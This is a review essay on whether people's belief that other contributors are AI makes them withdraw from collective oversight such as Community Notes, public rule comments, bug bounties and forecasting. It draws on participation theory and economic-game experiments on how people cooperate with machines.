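# Suspicion of AI-Generated Input and Human Participation in Collective Oversight

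## What collective oversight is and how suspicion could weaken it

Collective oversight means checking or steering a system, an institution or a body of content through contributions from many people who are free not to take part. Volunteers add corrections to misleading posts on social media, citizens comment on draft regulations, outside researchers report security flaws for a reward, and hobbyists forecast elections and interest rates on public websites. If contributors leave, the oversight stops or continues with a smaller, less varied group.

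Language models can now write a comment, a bug report or a forecast that passes for a person's work, so contributors have reason to wonder whether other contributors are real people. Suspicion here means a person's belief, correct or not, that a contribution, or a share of all contributions, came from a machine or from someone under a false identity. Inauthentic input is a contribution that does not come from the person, or the kind of person, it appears to come from. It does not have to involve AI. For example, a lobbying firm might sign strangers' names to letters. Withdrawal means contributing less, stopping, or never starting.

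### Four settings and what they need from numbers

The best-documented case of community moderation is Community Notes, on the social network X. A contributor might find that a photograph of a flood is six years old and write a note linking to the original. X shows the note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. According to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, newcomers begin by rating other people's notes and may write their own only after their ratings have matched the final verdicts often enough. An algorithm places raters on a spectrum of opinion by their past ratings and requires approval from opposing sides, so even a thousand like-minded raters cannot get a note published. The programme's own team, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer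 Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, put the effective minimum at ten ratings, and 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer. A shortage of ratings also delays notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an average wait of 15 hours before a note appears, by which point a post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

US federal agencies must announce most proposed rules and invite the public to comment with "data, views, or arguments." For example, a nurse might write that a proposed staffing rule cannot work on night shifts in small hospitals. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, notes in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) that courts expect an agency to show that it considered and answered any comment raising a significant issue. One well-informed letter can therefore matter more than ten thousand identical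 ones, though the Conference took no position on whether agencies should give weight to the number of comments. Large numbers of commenters still help in two ways. An agency cannot know in advance who has the information it lacks, so it has to ask many people. A rule also binds people who never voted on it, and its legitimacy rests partly on their having had a real chance to object.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws in software, such as a password-reset page that lets a stranger take over an account. Crowd red-teaming applies the idea to AI models, with many people trying to provoke output that the developer meant to prevent. Both need coverage above all. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 programmes on the platform HackerOne and found that the number of bugs grew with the number of enrolled researchers raised to the power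 1.10, so a programme with twice the researchers had about 2.1 times the bugs. No single researcher found most of the bugs in a programme. The paper's explanation is that each person brings a particular mix of skills and habits, exhausts what that mix can find, and moves on. However, the figure comes from comparing programmes, and buggier or better-paying software may simply attract more researchers.

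On a forecasting platform the contribution is a probability, such as 30% that a central bank cuts its rate by June, and the platform combines many of them into one number. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a member picked at random. How much smaller depends on independence. Suppose that each forecaster's error has variance σ², that nobody is systematically biased, and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. The error variance of the simple average of n forecasts is then

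σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As a crowd grows, its members' independent errors average out, but the errors they share remain. A hundred forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.2 are together about as accurate as five independent ones. A hundred accounts that all run the same model could be little more accurate than one.

### The claim and its three links

The claim at issue is that people will leave if they believe the other participants are machines, even when they are wrong. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make a version of this claim about online debate in general. They argue that when citizens realise that much of what they read may come from AI, they trust platforms and other users less, and that confusion and sheer volume then "could drive disengagement". They present this as conditional, and they note that platforms earn money from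 engagement and so have a motive to step in before users leave in large numbers.

*PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for online mental-health support, calls this kind of false belief "authorship spillover". Its participants, who had tried the tool, feared that once people knew such a tool existed, they would doubt every comment, including those written without it. This was a prediction about a community that had not yet experienced the tool.

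The claim is that inauthentic input leads to suspicion, suspicion leads people to withdraw, and their withdrawal makes oversight worse. Each of these three links needs its own evidence.

Suspicion can be only loosely related to inauthentic input. Readers may miss a well-made fake, and they may take a stiff or foreign-sounding writer for a bot. Schroeder and colleagues add that people can use false accusations to discredit real participants. Removing the bots will not remove any suspicion that comes from news stories and accusations.

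The main dispute is whether suspicion then leads people to withdraw. Someone who thinks half the comments on a rule are fake may decide that writing one is pointless, may write one because the fakes need an answer, or may keep commenting out of habit.

The damage from withdrawal depends on the setting and on who leaves. If the relation in Maillart and colleagues' data is causal, a bounty programme that loses half its researchers loses a little over half its bug reports. A forecasting crowd is far more robust. In the formula above, with ρ at 0.2, cutting a hundred forecasters to fifty raises the error variance by less than 4% if those who leave are typical. If the dissenters leave first and ρ climbs to 0.3, the variance rises by about half. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found that 1% of authors had written 36% of all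 helpful notes since 2024. Community Notes could therefore lose many occasional authors with little effect on the number of helpful notes. But those authors may also rate notes, and a shortage of raters from one political side would delay everyone's notes.

Inauthentic input can also harm collective oversight when no one stops participating. Mohammadi and colleagues describe simulations in which a small fraction of low-quality raters kept helpful notes from appearing. That harm is a reason to keep inauthentic input out, but it doesn't support the claim that suspicion makes people withdraw.

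### Other reasons why participation falls

A falling number of contributors is by itself weak evidence that suspicion is driving people away, because many such counts fall anyway. Maillart and colleagues studied bug bounty programmes before language models could write a plausible bug report. The weekly number of discoveries fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, so a typical programme had about a quarter as many in week 32 as in week 1. Existing programmes also received fewer reports in months when new ones opened.

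AI adds four causes of its own that an observer could mistake for suspicion.

Congestion is the extra sorting work created by a real flood of submissions. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists fifty kinds of submission that take almost no effort to produce with AI, including public comments, forum posts and proposed changes to open-source code. An interviewee in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) complained that AI floods moderators with questionable posts. Congestion can make moderators quit even when they know exactly which posts are synthetic.

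In substitution, people contribute less because they take the question or task to an AI system instead. For example, a reader who doubts a post on X can ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, without using Community Notes. In closure, organisers shut or narrow the channel, so people who would have contributed no longer can.

The remaining possibility is that AI does the job as well as people or better and leaves them less to do. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI writers on Community Notes. Miller and colleagues report that one of these, their own Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status in June 2026. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, only AI notes had reached that status. Raters see a label on every note these AI writers submit, so a human author who writes less because AI is already doing the job need not suspect anything.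 Forecasting may be going the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with the most accurate human forecasters known.

| Cause | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Participation falls where people believe that machines are present, even if the true number of machine contributions has not changed |
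| Congestion | The people who sort submissions leave first, and they return when a filter cuts the volume |
| Substitution | Activity falls most on questions that chatbots answer well, including on sites with hardly any machine-made posts |
| Closure | Activity drops on the date of a rule change, and would-be contributors turn up elsewhere |
| AI does the task better | Human contributions fall where good AI contributions arrive first, while total output holds steady or grows |

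Congestion is the hardest to separate from suspicion because one flood of synthetic posts can cause both extra work and suspicion. Separating them requires a case where one occurs without the other, such as a rumour of bots on a quiet forum, or a flood that a filter catches before most members see it.

### What each kind of evidence can show about cause

Experiments give the firmest answers. Researchers tell a random half of their participants that some of the others may be machines, so any difference in behaviour beyond chance is caused by what they were told, though the task is usually artificial and the stakes small. Message-by-message logs of what individuals wrote and did show the order of events, such as whether someone voiced a suspicion before going quiet, but they omit whatever people thought and did not type. Researchers can ask about those thoughts in surveys, but a respondent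 who says that bots would make them stop commenting may never act on that intention. Activity records, which count posts, notes or users over months and years, capture real withdrawal at full scale but don't identify its cause, because a new chatbot, a policy dispute and a wave of spam can all arrive in the same quarter. Case reports establish that something happened at least once and often trace the steps in detail, but they don't show how common it is, because journalists and officials rarely write up a comment period in which nothing went wrong.

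### Null results and equivalence tests

Some activity records contain a cut-off that can partly substitute for random assignment in an experiment. Community Notes publishes a note when its helpfulness score passes 0.4, and notes scoring just above or just below that differ mostly by luck. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared the authors of notes on either side of the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity, to test whether seeing a first note published makes an author more likely to write a second. They estimated a gain of 9.6 percentage points, on a base of about 69%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −3.3 to +23.5. The p-value was 0.14, meaning that if publication made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. That is above 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical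 significance.

This null result does not show that nothing happened, because the data fit a gain of twenty points about as well as they fit no effect. In 2025, before the data extended to June 2026, Mohammadi and colleagues cited the same research as showing a 5% increase in retention.

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual procedure. Researchers first decide what size of effect would be too small to matter. In a study of withdrawal, they might choose any change of less than five percentage points, up or down, in the share of people who contribute. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true effect is a rise of five points or more, the other against the hypothesis that it is a fall of five points or more. If they can reject both hypotheses,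 any real effect is probably smaller than five points. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 leads to the same decision. The choice of bounds is a judgment, and Tomek and colleagues want authors to state and defend it.

An effect can pass both kinds of test. In a very large sample, a drop of one point may be statistically significant and still fall inside the bounds, which means it is real but too small to matter. If an effect passes neither test, the study has not settled the question, as with the result on first-time authors.

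Ruling out small effects takes many participants. According to *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), if there is no real difference between two groups, a study needs about 70 people in each for an 80% chance of ruling out effects of half a standard deviation or more. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individuals differ.) For the same chance of ruling out effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more, it needs 429 people per group, and for 0.1 it needs 1,713. An experiment with fifty people per group that finds no withdrawal may therefore be unable to rule out a drop large enough to worry anyone who runs a forum.

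## Why suspicion might drive people away, and why it might not

Whether suspicion makes people withdraw depends on why they were contributing. Social scientists developed the main theories of why people take part or withdraw between the 1960s and about 2000, while studying elections, used-car markets, riots and laboratory games. These theories were not about AI-generated comments, so applying them to collective oversight requires some inference.

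### The chance of making a difference

In political science the standard starting point is a formula from Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*. A person votes if the reward R is positive, where

R = PB − C + D.

P is the voter's estimate of the chance that their vote decides the election. B is the benefit to the voter if the preferred candidate wins, and C is the time and trouble of voting. D is the satisfaction of voting whatever the result, mainly from having done their duty as a citizen.

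Suspicion most obviously lowers P, the perceived chance that one person's input will change the outcome. A nurse who believes that bots wrote most of the comments on a staffing rule may expect the agency to overlook hers. However, P is already close to zero in any large election, and millions of people vote anyway, perhaps out of duty. If duty is also the main reason people comment on regulations, a lower P should deter few of them.

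Critics objected that D makes the theory true by definition, since anyone who votes must have had a high enough D. Looking back in 2006, Ordeshook replied that nobody calls it a tautology to say that people enter restaurants because they are hungry. The objection still matters for the study of suspicion, because a researcher who infers a strong sense of duty from the fact that someone stayed can explain any result. To test the theory, researchers need to measure duty separately, for instance with survey questions asked before any suspicion arises.

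P can still matter when people care about others or when the group is small. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) argues that it can be rational to vote for the sake of other people's well-being. In a larger electorate one vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people, so the expected good done by voting stays roughly the same. A commenter with this motive has reason to care whether bots are drowning out real comments. In a small group, each person has more influence. A Community Notes contributor whose rating may be one of only ten has a real chance of changing the verdict, and fake raters would reduce that chance.

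### What the other contributors are doing

People may also contribute because others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or pay into a common project. The project returned 0.4 tokens to every member for each token paid in. Paying in one token therefore cost the giver a net 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6, so a selfish player would give nothing. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. The table determined the actual payment for one randomly chosen member of each group.

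Half the students gave more when the others gave more, a pattern called conditional cooperation. Thirteen gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, and six gave more as the others' contributions rose, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. Even the conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore expected contributions in a repeated game to "spiral downwards", as each round's slightly lower average becomes the standard for the next. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that the results largely held.

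A conditional cooperator on a forum has to estimate how many other people are making an effort. If she sees 300 comments and thinks machines wrote 200 of them, she concludes that 100 people have bothered to write, and she may then do less herself.

People who give more when others do may not be responding to other people at all. In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) varied what determined the others' contributions. In different rounds, these came from the group members, from strangers outside the group, or from a computer's random draws. In the last round, participants filled in their contribution tables against random numbers unconnected to anyone's contribution, and they still gave more when the number was higher. The paper attributes at least 40% of conditional cooperation to confusion and to anchoring, the pull of whatever number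 is in view. Most of the rest came from dislike of unequal payoffs, and almost none from reciprocity, the wish to return a kindness. People who are following the number on the screen have no reason to care who produced it, but those who dislike unequal burdens may still resent writing by hand while others leave the work to software.

An experiment in *Voter motivation and the quality of democratic choice* resembles oversight more closely, because its players had to decide whether to inform themselves before voting. When a petition for a vote succeeded, players became optimistic that others would acquire information, and they then acquired more themselves. Suspicion might have the opposite effect, though the experiment did not test that.

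These responses can add up to sudden changes in a group. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In one example, 100 people stand in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer cannot safely infer people's attitudes from what the crowd does.

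The same reasoning applies to leaving. Suppose that 100 forum members have these thresholds for posting, from 0 to 99, and that all of them post. A rumour then convinces every member that ten of the others are bots. Each now counts 89 other humans instead of 99, so the ten members with thresholds of 90 or more stop posting. The remaining 90 each see 89 others but believe that only 79 are human, so ten more stop. After ten rounds, one person is left. If every threshold had been below 50, nobody would have left. Granovetter also gives friends more weight than strangers, which suggests that members who know one another would be harder to drive away like this.

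### Whether readers can tell good work from bad

Contributors who trust one another may still leave because they expect readers to be suspicious. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the mechanism with used cars. Sellers know whether their cars are good but buyers do not, so all cars sell at one price. In one example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 2, every owner would sell, but the average quality would be 1, so buyers would pay at most 1.5. At 1.5, the owners of the best cars withdraw, the average falls to 0.75, and buyers would pay at most 1.125. This continues until nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

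In public comment, attention plays the role that price plays in Akerlof's market. An engineer who spends a weekend on a technical comment is competing with text that took ten seconds to generate. If agency staff expect most comments to be generated, they may skim them all. A weekend's work isn't worth it to the engineer if staff will only skim the result, so the engineer stops writing. The average comment then gets worse, and staff have even less reason to read closely. Akerlof counts the loss of honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose.

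He also describes remedies, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Oversight has some equivalents, such as a bug hunter's record of confirmed reports. Readers can often check the contribution itself as well. For example, a software maintainer can try to reproduce a bug, though this takes time. The mechanism should be weakest where checking is quick or where contributors have reputations.

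### A small model

A simple model combines several of these ideas. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Take N people whose costs of contributing are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each contributes if

b(1 − s) + d > cost,

where s is the share of all entries that people suspect of being machine-made, b is the value of being heard among real people, and d is the satisfaction of taking part regardless. The terms b(1 − s) and d correspond roughly to PB and D in the voting formula. Because the costs are evenly spread, the number of contributors is N × [b(1 − s) + d], provided that the bracket lies between 0 and 1.

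With N = 1000, b = 0.8 and d = 0, 800 people contribute when nobody suspects anything. That number falls to 600 if people suspect a quarter of the entries, and to 400 if they suspect half. People with costs just under 0.8 leave first, because contributing was barely worthwhile for them.

This treats the suspected share as fixed, but the share rises as people leave. Suppose people suspect 400 entries, however many others they accept as human. With 800 human contributors, the suspected share is 400 out of 1,200, or a third. The number of contributors then falls to 533, which raises the share to 43% and causes more people to leave. The table compares this crowd with one in which part of people's motive to contribute doesn't depend on who else is there.

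| Round | Contributors if b = 0.8 and d = 0 | Contributors if b = 0.6 and d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any suspicion | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 533 | 600 |
| 2 | 457 | 560 |
| 3 | 427 | 550 |
| Final level | 400 | about 546 |

With M suspected entries and d = 0, the number of contributors n settles when n = bN × n/(n + M), which gives n = bN − M. Each suspected entry therefore eventually reduces the number of human contributors by one, and 800 suspected entries would eventually empty the forum. In the crowd with d = 0.2, n solves n² − 400n − 80,000 = 0 when M is 400, which gives about 546. With 800 suspected entries, this crowd would still have 400 members, and it could never fall below 200.

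Both crowds start with 800 contributors, so counting them before the suspicion arises would not show which crowd is more vulnerable. The model leaves out a great deal, including differences in how suspicious people are, the possibility that the burden of taking part is unevenly spread, and the time spent checking what is real, which would add to that burden.

### Why a false belief is enough

The model does not include the true number of machine entries, so participation can fall even when there are none. Suppose the 400 suspected entries are letters that members of a patients' association sent using its template. If the other 1,000 people take the letters for bot output, their participation still falls from 800 to 400 in the crowd with d = 0.

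In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes a sound bank that becomes insolvent because enough depositors believe a rumour that it already is and withdraw their money. The belief that the consultation is no longer worth joining can come true in the same way, though the belief about the template letters never does, since the patients remain real. By the end, half the original contributors have left and suspected entries have grown from a third of the total to a half, so a newcomer would see more apparent evidence of bots than the people who started the rumour did.

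The comparison also suggests that withdrawal from a forum should be slower than a bank run, because a commenter who stays on a forum full of bots risks only a wasted hour or so. Depositors who wait may lose their savings, so they have reason to act even on a weak rumour.

### Why people might stay, or join

Suspicion could draw people in if they think the fakes support the other side. Someone who favours a rule and believes its opponents have sent thousands of bot-written objections may comment for the first time, to keep the real supporters from looking outnumbered. This fits the voting formula, because P rises when a contest looks closer, and most studies of turnout find that more people vote in close elections. Granovetter makes a similar point about riots. The arrival of police makes joining in riskier, but it may also make it more worthwhile for people with certain political views. Merton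 mentions in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. A warning that bots will swamp a consultation could be such a prophecy if it persuades enough people to write.

People have this motive only if they think the fakes might count. Someone who expects the agency to discard duplicates and weigh arguments has no need to answer a thousand copies of the same letter.

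Mobilisation in one group can also hide withdrawal in another. Suppose two political camps each have 400 active members. If suspicion reduces one camp to 300 and raises the other to 500, the total is still 800. A study that counted only the total would find no effect, but Community Notes could publish fewer notes because it needs agreement between opposing sides.

Committed participants may not care who else is present. In the model, the 200 people whose costs are below d = 0.2 contribute however many bots they suspect. Granovetter concedes that his theory is of little interest where most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because then few people are responding to others. He borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which pedestrians all open their umbrellas because of the rain, not because of one another. A volunteer who corrects a false date may likewise be responding to the error rather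 than to other participants.

In Thöni and Volk's pooled data from laboratory games, people who gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave were very rare. But those experiments recruited people to play a game with strangers. Volunteers who have moderated a forum for years chose to be there and kept coming back, so unconditional contributors are probably much more common among them. A few such people can also do much of the work, as the most active writers do on Community Notes.

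Many people may never ask who or what wrote the other entries. If only a quarter of the 1,000 people in the model think about it, and those people suspect half of all entries, participation falls from 800 to 700 in the crowd with d = 0, before any feedback. If everyone thought about it, participation would fall to 400. Telling participants in an experiment that some of the others may be machines makes all of them think about it. The experiment can therefore measure correctly how people respond to a suspicion and still overstate how much participation would fall on a site where the subject rarely comes up.

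### Predictions that separate the accounts

These explanations differ most clearly in who leaves first. If suspicion drives people away by reducing their chance of being heard, casual contributors should leave first, since they had the least reason to take part. Those who remain should be more committed on average, and the quality of contributions could rise. Under Akerlof's mechanism, people who put the most work into each contribution should leave early, so quality should fall faster than participation. If mobilisation is the stronger effect, newcomers should join, mostly from the side that believes the fake contributions are working against it.

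The accounts also differ on whether the agency's attention or other contributors' effort matters to people. A credible promise from an agency to read every comment in full should bring back those who left because they expected to be ignored, including the engineer with the weekend's work. It should do little for conditional cooperators, who want to know that other people are making an effort too. Telling them how many contributors have proved that they are real should work better.

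Suspicion of fakes should also do more damage where an institution adds up many people's input than where one good contribution can settle the matter. An honest rating carries less weight when many other raters are suspected of being fake, but a bug report keeps its value if the maintainer can reproduce the bug.

Threshold effects would show up in how participation falls and recovers. In the small model, participation falls gradually and recovers at once if people learn that the suspected entries were genuine. If people have thresholds, participation can hold steady through several rumours, then collapse after one that seems no worse, and fail to recover. For example, suppose two of the 100 forum members in the earlier example had threshold 2 and nobody had threshold 1. While all 100 are posting, everyone's threshold is met, so they all continue. If a false rumour reduces them to the one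 person with threshold 0, proving the rumour false brings nobody back, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to post.

If most people have not thought about whether posts are written by humans or machines, participation should depend on publicity about bots rather than on the number of bots. A forum could fill with machine-written posts for months without losing members over it, then lose some in the week a newspaper reports on them.

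## Experiments with economic games: known machines and possible machines

Economists and psychologists have tested some of these ideas by paying people to play simple games and varying what they tell each player about the others. Three of these games are most relevant here.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In one version, each earns 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 8 and the cooperator earns 1. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

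In a trust game, a sender can hand over some money, which the experimenter triples. The receiver then decides how much to return, so sending pays only if the receiver is trustworthy.

The third is the public goods game, which Fischbacher and colleagues used to study conditional cooperation. Each token a player pays into the shared account leaves that player worse off but the group as a whole better off.

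Oversight has a similar structure. Someone who spends ten minutes tracing the origin of a photograph does all the work and gets a tiny share of the benefit. There is some support for applying these money games to online communities, even though bots have no use for money. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023) found that people do not think bots want money, likes on social media, or to avoid a ban from Wikipedia, but do think that bots' programming makes them behave as if they wanted all of these.

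### When people believe the partner is a machine

People usually cooperate less with a partner they take to be a machine than with one they take to be human, a gap known as the machine penalty. The gap is hard to measure because machines also play differently from people, and players may be reacting to that difference.

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. They told about half of the players truthfully which one they faced and lied to the rest. Players who believed they faced a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, even when their partner was a person. What players were told made no detectable difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third. The researchers told another 190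 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this advice had no effect.

People also cooperate less in groups when they believe their partners are machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game with 1,988 people in groups of four, over 20 rounds with 20 tokens per round. Every player was human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. In the basic version of the game, those players contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round (95% confidence interval). A false belief about the other contributors was therefore enough to reduce contributions, at least when people held it confidently.

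In another version, players could pay 4 tokens to give someone else 12. They rewarded supposed humans at 73% of opportunities, but supposed machines at only 47%. If forum members behave the same way, a human contributor mistaken for a bot will get fewer thanks and upvotes. When players could both reward and punish one another, Makovi and colleagues no longer detected a machine penalty, but the confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 2.3 tokens, so a penalty of two tokens may have remained.

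The penalty also depends on how the machine behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied 1,152 people, mainly Chinese university students, who played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Some partners were agents running on GPT-4. Agents told to balance their own interest against the common one won about as much cooperation as humans did, even though players knew these partners were machines. Agents that nearly always cooperated won less, and selfish agents won least. Fair agents may still face a small penalty, because with 144 people per group, the experiment could reliably rule out only a penalty larger than about a third of a standard deviation.

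### When the partner may be a machine

Someone reading a comment thread rarely knows which comments came from machines. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment to compare known machines with possible ones. Of its 3,552 participants, 2,905 played the games and 647 tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's.

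In each pair, one player could have ChatGPT decide for them. In some pairs, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over. In others, the player chose whether to delegate, either openly or in secret. When the use of AI was open, the partner made one choice in case a person had decided and another in case ChatGPT had. When it was secret, the partner made a single choice without knowing which they faced. A real person always received the money.

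Besides a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, participants played three other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the stag hunt, players earn the most if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, two players earn more if they independently pick the same planet from a list of five.

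| Decision | Facing a person's decision | Facing ChatGPT's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: share who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: average amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: share who picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
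| Ultimatum game: average minimum acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Dvorak and colleagues combined these decisions into a payoff index, which is higher when people make choices that tend to raise the players' earnings. When chance determined whether a person or ChatGPT decided, the index averaged 0.69 towards people and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. The gap was wider when partners could choose whether to delegate to ChatGPT. The index then averaged 0.71 towards people who had chosen not to delegate and 0.63 towards ChatGPT. Players' caution was misplaced in the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated.

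When players did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, the index was 0.71, no lower than with a known human. Their choices resembled those towards humans in every game. They weren't assuming that everyone played honestly, since they said in a questionnaire that others were likely to delegate. Delegation was in fact common, and it rose from 38% of decisions when it was open to 41% when it was hidden. (A 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, gave slightly different figures, including 42% for hidden delegation and 57% for cooperation with humans in the prisoner's dilemma.)

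The researchers tested only whether uncertainty lowered the index, not whether the two averages were equivalent. But a 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages, spreads and sample sizes, runs from roughly −0.005 to +0.037. If players had reduced their generosity in proportion to the 41% chance of facing ChatGPT, the index would have dropped by about 0.016, which is outside that range. The experiment is good evidence that the possibility of facing a machine did not reduce cooperation in these games.

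Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI act as if they were dealing with a human. The question format may also have contributed to the result, since asking players to state one choice for a person and another for ChatGPT may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Community Notes labels AI-written notes, so its raters see a similar contrast. People reading an unlabelled forum are closer to the players who made one choice without knowing whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT.

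Wang and colleagues also ran their experiment with players who knew only that they were dealing with "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results did not change. Fair agents again did about as well as humans, and the other agents did worse. Players apparently responded to their partners' behavior, which they could observe, even when they couldn't be sure whether those partners were human or machine.

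Suspicion in the ChatGPT experiment may have been milder than it would be on a real site, for two reasons. First, players had little to base suspicion on. The 647 raters could not reliably identify ChatGPT's decisions in any game except the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they could also read a written justification for each decision, they beat chance in four of the five games. Public comments and forum posts are text, so readers may become convinced, rightly or wrongly, that a particular contributor is a machine.

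In the ChatGPT experiment, the AI also made every decision on behalf of a person, who received the money. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that players cared considerably more about a machine partner's earnings if a human would receive them. The ChatGPT experiment is therefore more relevant to a commenter who suspects that other people used AI to write their letters than to one who suspects a bot farm with no genuine commenters behind it.

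### One machine in a group

A forum user who suspects bots usually thinks only some of the contributors are bots. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested mixed groups of three people and one bot in a ten-round public goods game, with 100 tokens per player per round. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Players saw only the group's total contribution.

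The 236 participants in the final sample gave almost the same amount under either label. The AI-labelled groups averaged 0.4 tokens less, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. The interval lies within the ±5-token bounds of Mutzner and colleagues' equivalence test, so any effect of the label was probably smaller than 5 tokens. A typical contribution was about 41 tokens, so a drop of roughly 9% is still consistent with the interval.

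The equivalence test has some weaknesses. The researchers did not register its bounds before collecting the data. Their statistical model accounts for repeated choices by the same person but not for group members influencing one another, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

Afterwards, 44 participants (18.6%) said they had at some point doubted whether the group's composition was as described. Those in the "human" groups who suspected a bot were right. When the 44 were excluded, the estimated effect of the human label in the main regression rose from 1.1 to 3.1 tokens. It remained far from significant (p = 0.40), but the equivalence result applies only to the full sample. The participants' disbelief was therefore probably not masking a large effect of the label, but the analysis does not show whether the doubters gave less, which would bear more directly on suspicion.

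Participants also showed no clear reaction to whether the bot gave everything or nothing. One member's behaviour is hard to notice in a four-person total, and the label may have seemed equally unimportant. On a platform that shows each contribution under its author's name, people can single out the suspected machine.

The share of machines seems to matter too. In an exploratory part of their experiment, Makovi and colleagues told some players that only one or two of their three partners were machines. These players contributed about as much as players who believed that everyone was human. Players contributed less only when they believed that all three partners were machines.

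This pattern does not fit the small model described earlier, in which participation falls steadily as the suspected share rises. One possible explanation is that a contribution still helps somebody as long as the group includes one other person. If all the others are machines, a contribution helps no human except the giver, who gets back less than they put in. Oversight is different because its benefits go mostly to people who do not contribute. A nurse's comment on a staffing rule can help patients even if bots wrote every other comment. The drop in contributions in all-machine groups may therefore overstate how much suspicion would discourage someone who comments to help patients.

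### Paying to punish people who use AI

People may also react against the person they suspect of using AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid people to count emojis in five pictures, in most cases with the option of looking up a language model's answer. They then told a separate sample of 491 British adults how often various workers had used the model. All the workers these adults judged had answered every question correctly and earned a bonus of 100 tokens, worth £1. Each judge had 40 tokens and could destroy five tokens of a worker's bonus for each one spent, but gained nothing by doing so.

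On average, judges destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to the model and 36% of the bonus of workers who had used it for all five pictures. Punishment rose with each additional use. Judges differed widely, and half of them destroyed no more than a fifth of the heaviest users' bonuses. Judges who often used language models themselves increased their punishment less as use rose.

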